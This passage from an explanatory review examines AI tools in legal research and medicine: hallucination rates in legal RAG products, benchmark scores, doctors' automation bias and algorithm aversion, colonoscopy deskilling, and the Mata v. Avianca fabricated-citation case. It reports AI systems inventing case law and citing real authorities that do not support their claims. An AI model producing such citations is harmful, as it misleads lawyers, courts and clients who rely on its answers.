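Better quality and shorter times together do not fully explain the 140% increase in quality per minute. Even if the largest quality gain with o1-preview (28%) and the largest time saving (28%) had occurred on the same assignment, average quality divided by average time would have risen by only 78%. The researchers probably calculated the ratio for each student before averaging, which gives very fast students a lot of weight. For example, a student who scores 5 points in 20 minutes earns 0.25 points a minute, and one who scores 5 in 100 minutes earns 0.05. The average of these rates is 0.15, although together the two students earned 10 points in 120 minutes, or 0.08 a minute. The students in the study also timed themselves.

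These time savings are about the same as those in the 2023 trial. The comparison is loose because the assignments were different, but the newer tools seem to have changed the quality of the work more than its speed.

Two law firms (Fredrikson & Byron and Robins Kaplan) and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex gave students free access to their products but contributed no money. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, about six weeks after it ended, so the registration cannot show that they chose their measures before seeing the data.

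### From students to practising lawyers

Practising lawyers might benefit less than these students. They have written dozens of memos and need little help organising one, and in the 2023 trial the strongest students tended to gain least. Lawyers might also catch errors that students would miss, which would make the tool safer for them to use. The trials can't show which effect is larger. No opposing lawyer challenged the students' motions, no judge ruled on them, and no client's case depended on them. The researchers in Kenya followed thousands of patients after their visits, but there is no comparable trial in legal research. Much more capable models have also replaced o1-preview and GPT-4o, which both date from 2024.

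There still seems to be no randomised trial of practising lawyers using current tools on real matters. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier test in which four intellectual-property lawyers saved a lot of time checking dataset licences, but that test did not measure the change in accuracy. Worledge and colleagues' own experiment used a recent, purpose-built tool, but the participants were again law students.

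The experiment concerned debt collection in Los Angeles. If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit over an unpaid debt, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so usually only court staff check for mistakes. The staff receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

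The researchers' tool, Default Assistant, checks a case against seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. It makes a recommendation on each and highlights the supporting passages in the filings. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On requirements that involved searching many pages, the tool cut errors by as much as 62%. The students had more time per case than court staff do. The researchers who ran the trial also designed the tool, so an independent test would be useful.

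Accuracy had not improved consistently in Schwarcz's trial. It probably did here because the file contained everything the students needed. They did not have to find the law, and they could check each recommendation against a highlighted quotation. The one accuracy gain with o1-preview came under similar conditions. Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. On this evidence, AI is most useful when it shows a lawyer where to look in documents she already has.

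Public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, seem to have reached a similar view. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people working in public defence in the United States, who saw the most promise in reviewing evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and less in legal research. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a collaboration with New Jersey's public defender office that tried NotebookLM, a RAG tool, for answering legal questions. Neither its answers nor the results of a tool for searching case law were accurate enough or easy enough to verify. The collaborators turned instead to searching the office's own past briefs, which its lawyers already trusted. Both papers report the experience of working lawyers rather than the results of controlled comparisons.

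### How research tools go wrong with real cases

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) should suit legal research well, since the law is written down and a model given the right judgment is less likely to invent one. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues from Stanford and Yale tested three commercial RAG tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They compared each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved, so they could often see roughly where the tool had gone wrong.

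Some errors began with the search, because search software usually looks for passages worded like the question, and similar words can have unrelated legal meanings. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of moral turpitude, a different concept. Another question described a plane crash and asked whether the court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence, which a lawyer would have worked out before starting to search.

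A relevant passage may also state law that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion with the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that described the old standard and that no court had overturned. A lawyer who checked only whether the case existed and had not been overturned would have found nothing wrong.

A model can misread even a suitable judgment. Judges set out each side's arguments and the rulings of lower courts before giving their own decision, and a model may present those arguments or rulings as the court's view. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the company that ran the game. In several other answers, the tool stated the opposite of what a court had decided.

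Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect the software wrote the statement first, added citations afterwards and left out any cases Westlaw had flagged as overruled. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

The collection that a RAG tool searches can itself contain false material. In 2023 a judge attached to a ruling a case that ChatGPT had invented, as an example of what lawyers must not cite. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis copied the full text of the case into their databases, complete with links, and removed it within days. A RAG tool that searched either database during those days could have found the fake case and quoted it accurately.

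The causes of hallucination varied in frequency between tools. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers in which Magesh and colleagues found each cause. Some answers had more than one cause.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, place or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
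| The model reasoned wrongly from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a better model might have improved its answers a good deal. Lexis+ AI more often retrieved the wrong documents, a problem that a better model can do less to fix.

### What the 17% to 33% figure means

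Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to each tool. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in just over one answer in six, and Westlaw's tool in one in three. All three did better than GPT-4 working without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI's low rate is misleading, because 62% of its responses were incomplete, mostly because it had a much smaller collection to search. Only 19% of its responses were accurate, so about half of the cited answers it did give were hallucinated.

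The vendors had promised much more. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies could defend these statements by defining "hallucination" narrowly. The links in Lexis+ AI did lead to real documents, and the executive seems to have meant only invented cases and statutes. But a real case does not help a client if it does not support the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should ask whether a source supports the claim for the relevant place, date and court. Thomson Reuters has since moved closer to this view. In its description of CoCoBench, its own test, the company says that simple scoring can hide failures such as citing a real authority that does not support the proposition (Thomson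 Reuters, 2026).

There are fairer objections to the 17% figure. The researchers chose hard questions, including some with false premises, and did not claim to measure the error rate in everyday use. One false statement was enough to fail a whole answer, which counted against Westlaw's tool because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. No lawyers answered the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether an associate would have a lower error rate.

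The 17% to 33% figure is also out of date, because it describes three products as they were in spring 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study did not cover LexisNexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Writers in 2026 still quote the figure as if it described the tools on sale.

### Newer tests of legal tools

The largest recent comparison with lawyers comes from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. In July 2025 it put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions with any resources they liked except generative AI. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71% and took about 23 minutes per question, according to LawNext's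 *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal products scored 76% for the quality of their sources, compared with 70% for ChatGPT.

The scoring method may have lowered the lawyers' scores. Law firms wrote the model answers, and a short reply that left out an expected point lost marks even if a client would have found it sufficient. The lawyers had fewer answers that scored zero. They also could not ask follow-up questions, as they would in practice. The AI products got only a single prompt and could not use features designed for particular jobs. This probably mattered most for a question about the law in all 50 states, which every participant struggled with. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that Westlaw and Lexis both advertise special tools for such surveys, with Lexis promising to do in minutes what used to take weeks.

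Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the Vals AI comparison, and vLex withdrew Vincent AI before publication. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before the results appear, and no licensing test requires vendors to stay. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal AI tools perform overall, since a company that expects a poor result can leave. Vals AI also says that at least one participant is its customer. LexisNexis had earlier withdrawn Lexis+ AI from most of a February 2025 Vals AI test. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that lawyers beat the tools in that test at editing contracts and at searching US company filings.

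The lawyers in Vals AI's comparison worked without AI, so it doesn't measure whether AI assistance improves their work. Doctors working on written cases often left out AI's good suggestions, and it is unknown whether lawyers would do the same with a research tool that outscores them.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of eight generations of general-purpose ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently as the models improved. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

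The newest scores depend heavily on how strict the marking is. Harvey (2026), which sells AI to law firms, reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on one of Harvey's own tests, BigLaw Bench. The model scored 2.5% on another, the Legal Agent Benchmark, which counts a task only if the model gets every part right. In October, Vals AI (2026) ran the Legal Agent Benchmark on unpublished tasks, and the models ranked 26th to 33rd scored between 1.7% and 5%.

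The two tests use different tasks, but arithmetic shows how such scores can coexist. Suppose an assignment has 50 requirements and a model independently has a 93% chance of meeting each one. Its draft would meet 46 or 47 of them on average, but the chance of meeting all 50 would be only about 2.7% (0.93^50). That draft could save a lawyer hours, but she would still have to find the three or four requirements it missed.

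## How does AI assistance affect professional judgement?

AI assistance usually makes doctors' judgements more accurate, but it also leads them to abandon some correct answers when the AI is wrong. In two experiments that reported detailed counts, doctors lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. The evidence is less clear on whether working with AI weakens doctors' unaided skill. Endoscopists at four Polish centres found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after it was introduced, but a Norwegian study found no lasting decline.

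Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate independent checking. Deskilling is the loss of a professional's unaided ability after working with a tool, and it shows only when the professional works without the tool. An average score can hide both problems. If AI leads a doctor to correct ten wrong answers in 100 but change ten right answers to wrong ones, her accuracy stays the same, even though ten patients now get wrong answers when she alone would have given them right ones.

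### The CORA experiment

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separately counted the answers that doctors changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong after seeing AI advice. They built CORA, a RAG tool that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctors first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own choice. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

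Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts give the following breakdown:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
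| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The middle rows give two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the doctor switched to CORA's answer, out of those where the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right. This was 110 of 171, or 64.3%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which doctors kept their original answer, out of those where they were right and CORA was wrong. This was 31 of 48, or 64.6%. A doctor with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. One who always accepted CORA's answer would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse.

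These doctors were somewhere in between. They more often failed to take right advice (61 times) than gave up a right answer for wrong advice (17 times). They abandoned 23 right answers in all, but CORA had agreed with the doctor on the other six, so automation bias cannot explain those. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time.

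The experiment had no group that looked at the questions again without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from doctors reconsidering their answers. The last row of the table suggests that this effect was small, since none of the 44 doctors' answers improved when CORA was also wrong. The questions also favoured CORA, because Chanda and colleagues used only those for which the software rated its evidence as sufficient, which was fewer than half of the original set.

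### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Doctors' reactions to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought its citations supported its answer.

| | No passage seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor held firm (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

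Doctors almost always resisted a wrong answer when nothing seemed to support it, but they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support the wrong one.

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals, 79% to 100% without apparent support and 17% to 53% with it, do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly assign convincing citations to answers. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a doctor who already found the answer persuasive may have been readier to see support for it. In that case, the rating would partly be a result of her deference rather than its cause.

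A passage can concern the right disease and drug without answering the question. A guideline might recommend a cream for the patient's rash, for example, but not cover its use in pregnancy. Magesh and colleagues found the same problem in legal research tools, which cited real cases for claims those cases did not support.

Checking citations is still worthwhile. When most of the doctors who rated a question found at least one supporting passage, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But about one supported answer in 14 was wrong, and doctors found those errors the hardest to resist. The experiment also made checking easy and compulsory, whereas a doctor in a busy clinic may not open the sources at all. No answer had more than five sources, software highlighted the relevant sentences, and doctors had to rate every passage before continuing.

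### How accurate does the AI need to be?

These measures make it possible to estimate when advice will help overall. Let *a* be the doctor's accuracy without AI and *m* the AI's accuracy. The doctor gains when she is wrong, the AI is right and she switches. She loses when she is right, the AI is wrong and she gives in. The change in her accuracy is therefore:

gain = (1 − a) × m × RAIR − a × (1 − m) × (1 − RSR)

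With the figures from the CORA experiment (*a* = 0.708, RAIR = 0.643, RSR = 0.646), this becomes:

gain = 0.188 × m − 0.251 × (1 − m)

An AI would help these doctors if it were right more than about 57% of the time, and harm them if it were right less often.

Doctors who are right 71% of the time can benefit from a tool that is right only 60% of the time because they switch to right advice more often (64% of cases) than to wrong advice (35%). If they accepted all advice, the formula would reduce to *m* − *a*, and the AI would help only if it were more accurate than they were.

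The more accurate a doctor is, the more accurate an AI must be to improve her decisions. A doctor who is right 90% of the time has few errors to correct and many right answers that wrong advice could lead her to change. With the same RAIR and RSR, she would benefit only from an AI that was right more than 83% of the time.

The formula assumes that the doctor and the AI make their errors independently, but both are more likely to err on hard questions. CORA was wrong on 20% of the questions that doctors got wrong and on 9% of those they got right. This is one reason the real gain was 11.8 percentage points, rather than the 13.3 that the formula predicts at CORA's actual accuracy.

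The formula also assumes that reliance stays fixed as the AI gets better or worse, but a doctor would probably stop trusting a tool that was wrong four times in ten. Even for these doctors, RSR could plausibly lie anywhere from 51% to 78%, and that alone would put the break-even point anywhere from 0.65 to 0.45. The formula counts all mistakes equally, although mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole matters far more than choosing the second-best cream for eczema.

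### Wrong advice in other experiments

Some experiments have found much stronger automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

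Breast-screening readers can also be misled when the software fails to mark a cancer. In a study of ten readers in Britain's National Health Service, median sensitivity on the cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the scan was clear.

These studies show how easily bad advice can sway a specialist, but they can't be used to estimate how often it harms patients, because both included far more AI errors than a screening programme would. In a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so any automation bias the software caused did not outweigh its benefit.

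The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cancerous cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts made their estimates alone first, then with AI two weeks later. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common test.

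In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert who was right without the AI followed it to the wrong side of the line. In 29, an expert who was wrong without the AI followed it to the right side. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. But on average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI than without it.

Both results are possible because a small shift can cross a threshold. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20% and the AI's figure is 40%. If she settles on 30%, she has moved only halfway towards the AI's figure, but she will now send off a sample with too little tumour DNA, and the test may miss a mutation. Experts in this experiment typically moved about halfway, giving the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own. Psychologists call this pull towards a number someone has just seen anchoring.

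The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. It is therefore not comparable with the 35% of right answers that doctors gave up in the CORA experiment, which covers only cases where wrong advice could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the 38 changes may also have been due to chance. The experts never repeated the task without AI, and a person who says 24% one week might well say 26% two weeks later.

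Time pressure made the mistakes bigger but not more frequent. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong AI advice led them to change 19 correct judgements with the countdown and the same number without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

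Counting every agreement with a wrong AI prediction as automation bias can overstate the problem, because the clinician may have been wrong without AI too. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist was also wrong without AI, while in the other 12 the pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it.

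There were only 12 because the software was rarely wrong, not because the pathologists were good at resisting its errors. The counts imply the pathologists had been right on their own in fewer than 40 of the 120 cases, so they gave up at least three in ten of those right answers. That is close to the rate in the CORA experiment, despite a different specialty and a very different kind of AI.

### Rejecting right advice

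In the lung study, too, pathologists lost far more accuracy by not following the software than by following it. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with AI, but the software alone was right 97.7% of the time. In roughly 340 diagnoses, the pathologist was wrong even though the software had shown the right answer. Clinical officers at Penda also left much good advice unused.

| Experiment | Decisions with AI | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up for wrong advice | Doctor wrong although AI was right |
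|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 110 | 17 | 67 |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,264 | 477 | 12 | About 340 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 560 | 29 | 38 | Not reported |

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to distrust advice from software. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, even when researchers told participants that the software was more accurate than they were. The aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

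*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how doctors view LLMs' diagnostic reasoning, found that doctors' scepticism often arose because they could not see how the model had gathered the evidence for its conclusion. This fits the CORA results, in which doctors accepted only a third of correct advice when no citation seemed to support it. A doctor who cannot tell whether a surprising suggestion is correct or made up may reasonably keep her own view. But if the tool is right nearly 98% of the time, as in the lung study, a doctor who keeps overruling it will usually be wrong.

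Disagreement with AI is therefore not always a sign of healthy independence. A hospital that only warned its staff to be more sceptical might prevent a few of the errors in the table's fourth column but cause many more of the kind in the fifth.

### Judging first

A common proposal is for professionals to form their own view before they see the AI's, so that the AI cannot anchor them. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes this practice in its description of well-calibrated reliance.

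Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice does not prevent automation bias. Every doctor in the CORA experiment answered first, yet when CORA was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who judged first did no better on average than those who saw the AI's opinion first. An average score cannot show whether judging first helps in the few cases where the AI is wrong, where it should matter most.

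Judging first also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer, which is needed to calculate RAIR or RSR. A hospital that kept such records for a sample of cases could find out whether its own doctors trust a tool too much or too little. This takes some extra time, and the AI must not be given the doctor's answer, since GPT-4 tended to echo doctors' answers in Everett's trial.

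### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations that should help doctors spot bad AI advice have so far mostly made the advice more persuasive. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study of written cases in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, even when they came with a visual explanation. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of a scan that influenced the software, made radiologists quicker to defer to its diagnoses, whether right or wrong. In another study, people without medical training trusted AI answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones.

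Many methods for explaining an AI system's prediction work out a plausible reason afterwards, and that reason may not reflect how the system made the prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A doctor who sees only one explanation can't tell whether another method would contradict it.

AI advice may be safest when it is easy to check. When software draws a box around a possible growth during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at that spot and judge for herself. When an LLM proposes a rare diagnosis, checking it takes almost as much work as making the diagnosis. This could explain why AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the idea directly.

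Chanda and colleagues propose that tools should warn the user when the search found only weak evidence, and should show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes her answer. These ideas are reasonable to trial, but the doctors in their own experiment already had to rate every source, so another mandatory check may not achieve much.

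Confidence scores are another option, but none of the experiments above compared the same advice with and without a score. A score would help only if it were clearly lower for wrong answers than for right ones, because a tool that reports 95% confidence in everything makes its mistakes more convincing.

A doctor's own confidence is also an unreliable guide. The lung pathologists' average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 with AI. The experts in Rosbach's study also became more confident, and they relied on the AI more when they felt more confident while using it. A doctor may feel sure partly because the software's answer matches hers, and that feeling is just as strong when both answers are wrong.

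### Training

Wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

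About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both averages include three cases in which the advice was sound for both groups. If the errors did not affect scores on those cases, the gap on the three altered cases was about 28 points.

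Automation bias explains only part of that gap, because the doctors with flawed advice also missed out on the good advice that the others received for the same three cases. The trial had no third group working without AI, so the results don't show whether wrong advice made doctors worse than they would have been alone. It also had no untrained doctors, so the results don't show whether the course helped; untrained doctors might have done even worse.

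Coaching on a particular tool, as at Penda, may be more useful than a general course. But Penda's coaching addressed officers ignoring good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias, and it could make automation bias worse if it taught them to accept every alert. A better course would give people right and wrong advice on realistic cases and then show them which advice they had accepted. The doctors in the CORA experiment got no such feedback, so they had no chance to learn when to trust the advice.

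*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether a chatbot's assessments were ending up in doctors' notes. A classifier (software that sorts texts into groups) did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors were not copying the assessments wholesale, but it does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

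### What this could mean for lawyers

Choi's and Schwarcz's trials with law students do not provide a RAIR or an RSR. No student did the same task both with and without AI, so it is impossible to tell which errors the AI introduced and which the students would have made anyway.

The formula can still give a rough estimate of how AI advice might affect lawyers' accuracy. Suppose that the accuracy scores in Vals AI's comparison (71% for lawyers, about 80% for the legal products) were shares of right answers, and that lawyers responded to advice as the doctors in the CORA experiment did. The lawyers' accuracy would then rise from 71% to about 81%. Out of 100 questions, they would correct 15 wrong answers and change five right ones to wrong ones.

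Lawyers may be better at this than doctors, since they are trained to read judgments closely. But the CORA result is especially worrying for legal research, where many wrong answers cite real cases on the right subject.

The CORA experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could ask lawyers to answer a question, show them an AI answer with its cited cases, have them mark which cases support it, and let them revise their own answer. Some of the wrong AI answers should cite irrelevant cases and others should cite cases that look convincing, and researchers should randomly assign which lawyers see which. This would also fix the main weakness of the original experiment, which didn't control how convincing the citations were.

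### Do doctors lose skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained in an analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

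One possible explanation is that endoscopists get used to waiting for the software to mark a growth. An earlier study found that endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. If that habit continued when the AI was off, they would miss growths they used to find.

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. The heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or rushed. The centres may also have changed how they worked in other ways the study did not measure. If endoscopists tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would have fallen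 without any loss of skill.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might just have changed their habits. The distinction doesn't matter to a patient whose adenoma was missed, but it affects the remedy, because doctors can drop a bad habit much faster than they can relearn a lost skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, argued that doctors may be redirecting their attention rather than getting worse. With AI watching for growths, an endoscopist might concentrate on getting a clear view of the whole bowel. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails, and they recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate records of performance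 with and without it.

In a published reply, Budzyń's team called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. They also suggested that existing trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may already have become worse at working without it. Suppose a group of doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI was introduced, and now find them in 22% without it and 28% with it. A trial would measure a gain of six percentage points from AI, although patients would be no better off than before.

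### Later studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same decline in Norway. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Thirteen endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

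| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's polyp detection rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three found more polyps at the end than at the start and three found fewer.

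This result does not directly contradict the Polish study, because the two measured unaided work at different times. Budzyń's team measured it while the same doctors were using AI for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the doctors no longer had AI. Both results could be right if AI encourages a bad habit that fades once doctors have to work without AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

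The Norwegian result does not rule out a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for an average of two years by the last phase, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

A three-year study in Japan found that endoscopists' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline while they were also using AI. The conditions were closer to those in the Polish study, but the endoscopists could also have improved through ordinary learning over three years. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found large adenomas more often in the examinations without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may distract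 doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese study was also observational, so the patients examined without AI may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

Together, these studies suggest that a temporary change in behaviour is more likely than a permanent loss of skill, at least among doctors who trained before AI. They provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start and may never learn to do the work unaided. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and concern was greater among those with less than ten years in practice. The survey did not measure whether skill loss had occurred.

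Deskilling is easier to study in colonoscopy than in legal research because clinics already record what each doctor finds. A law firm would have to give its associates regular exercises without AI, and mark the results, to find out whether they were losing their research skills.

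## Why do invented citations keep reaching the courts?

Invented citations keep reaching the courts because lawyers file AI-written text without opening the cases it cites, and colleagues sign it without reading it. People without a lawyer file even more invented citations than lawyers do. By 10 October 2026, a public database listed 2,184 court decisions worldwide that dealt with hallucinated material, 1,492 of them in the United States. Courts have responded with fines, suspensions and new rules, but the number of cases is still rising, and nobody has shown that any of these measures reduces it.

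### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

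Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from relatives and the press and took it for a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and it gave a general answer without citing any cases. Assuming that supporting cases existed, he then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. He never had the full text of any invented decision.

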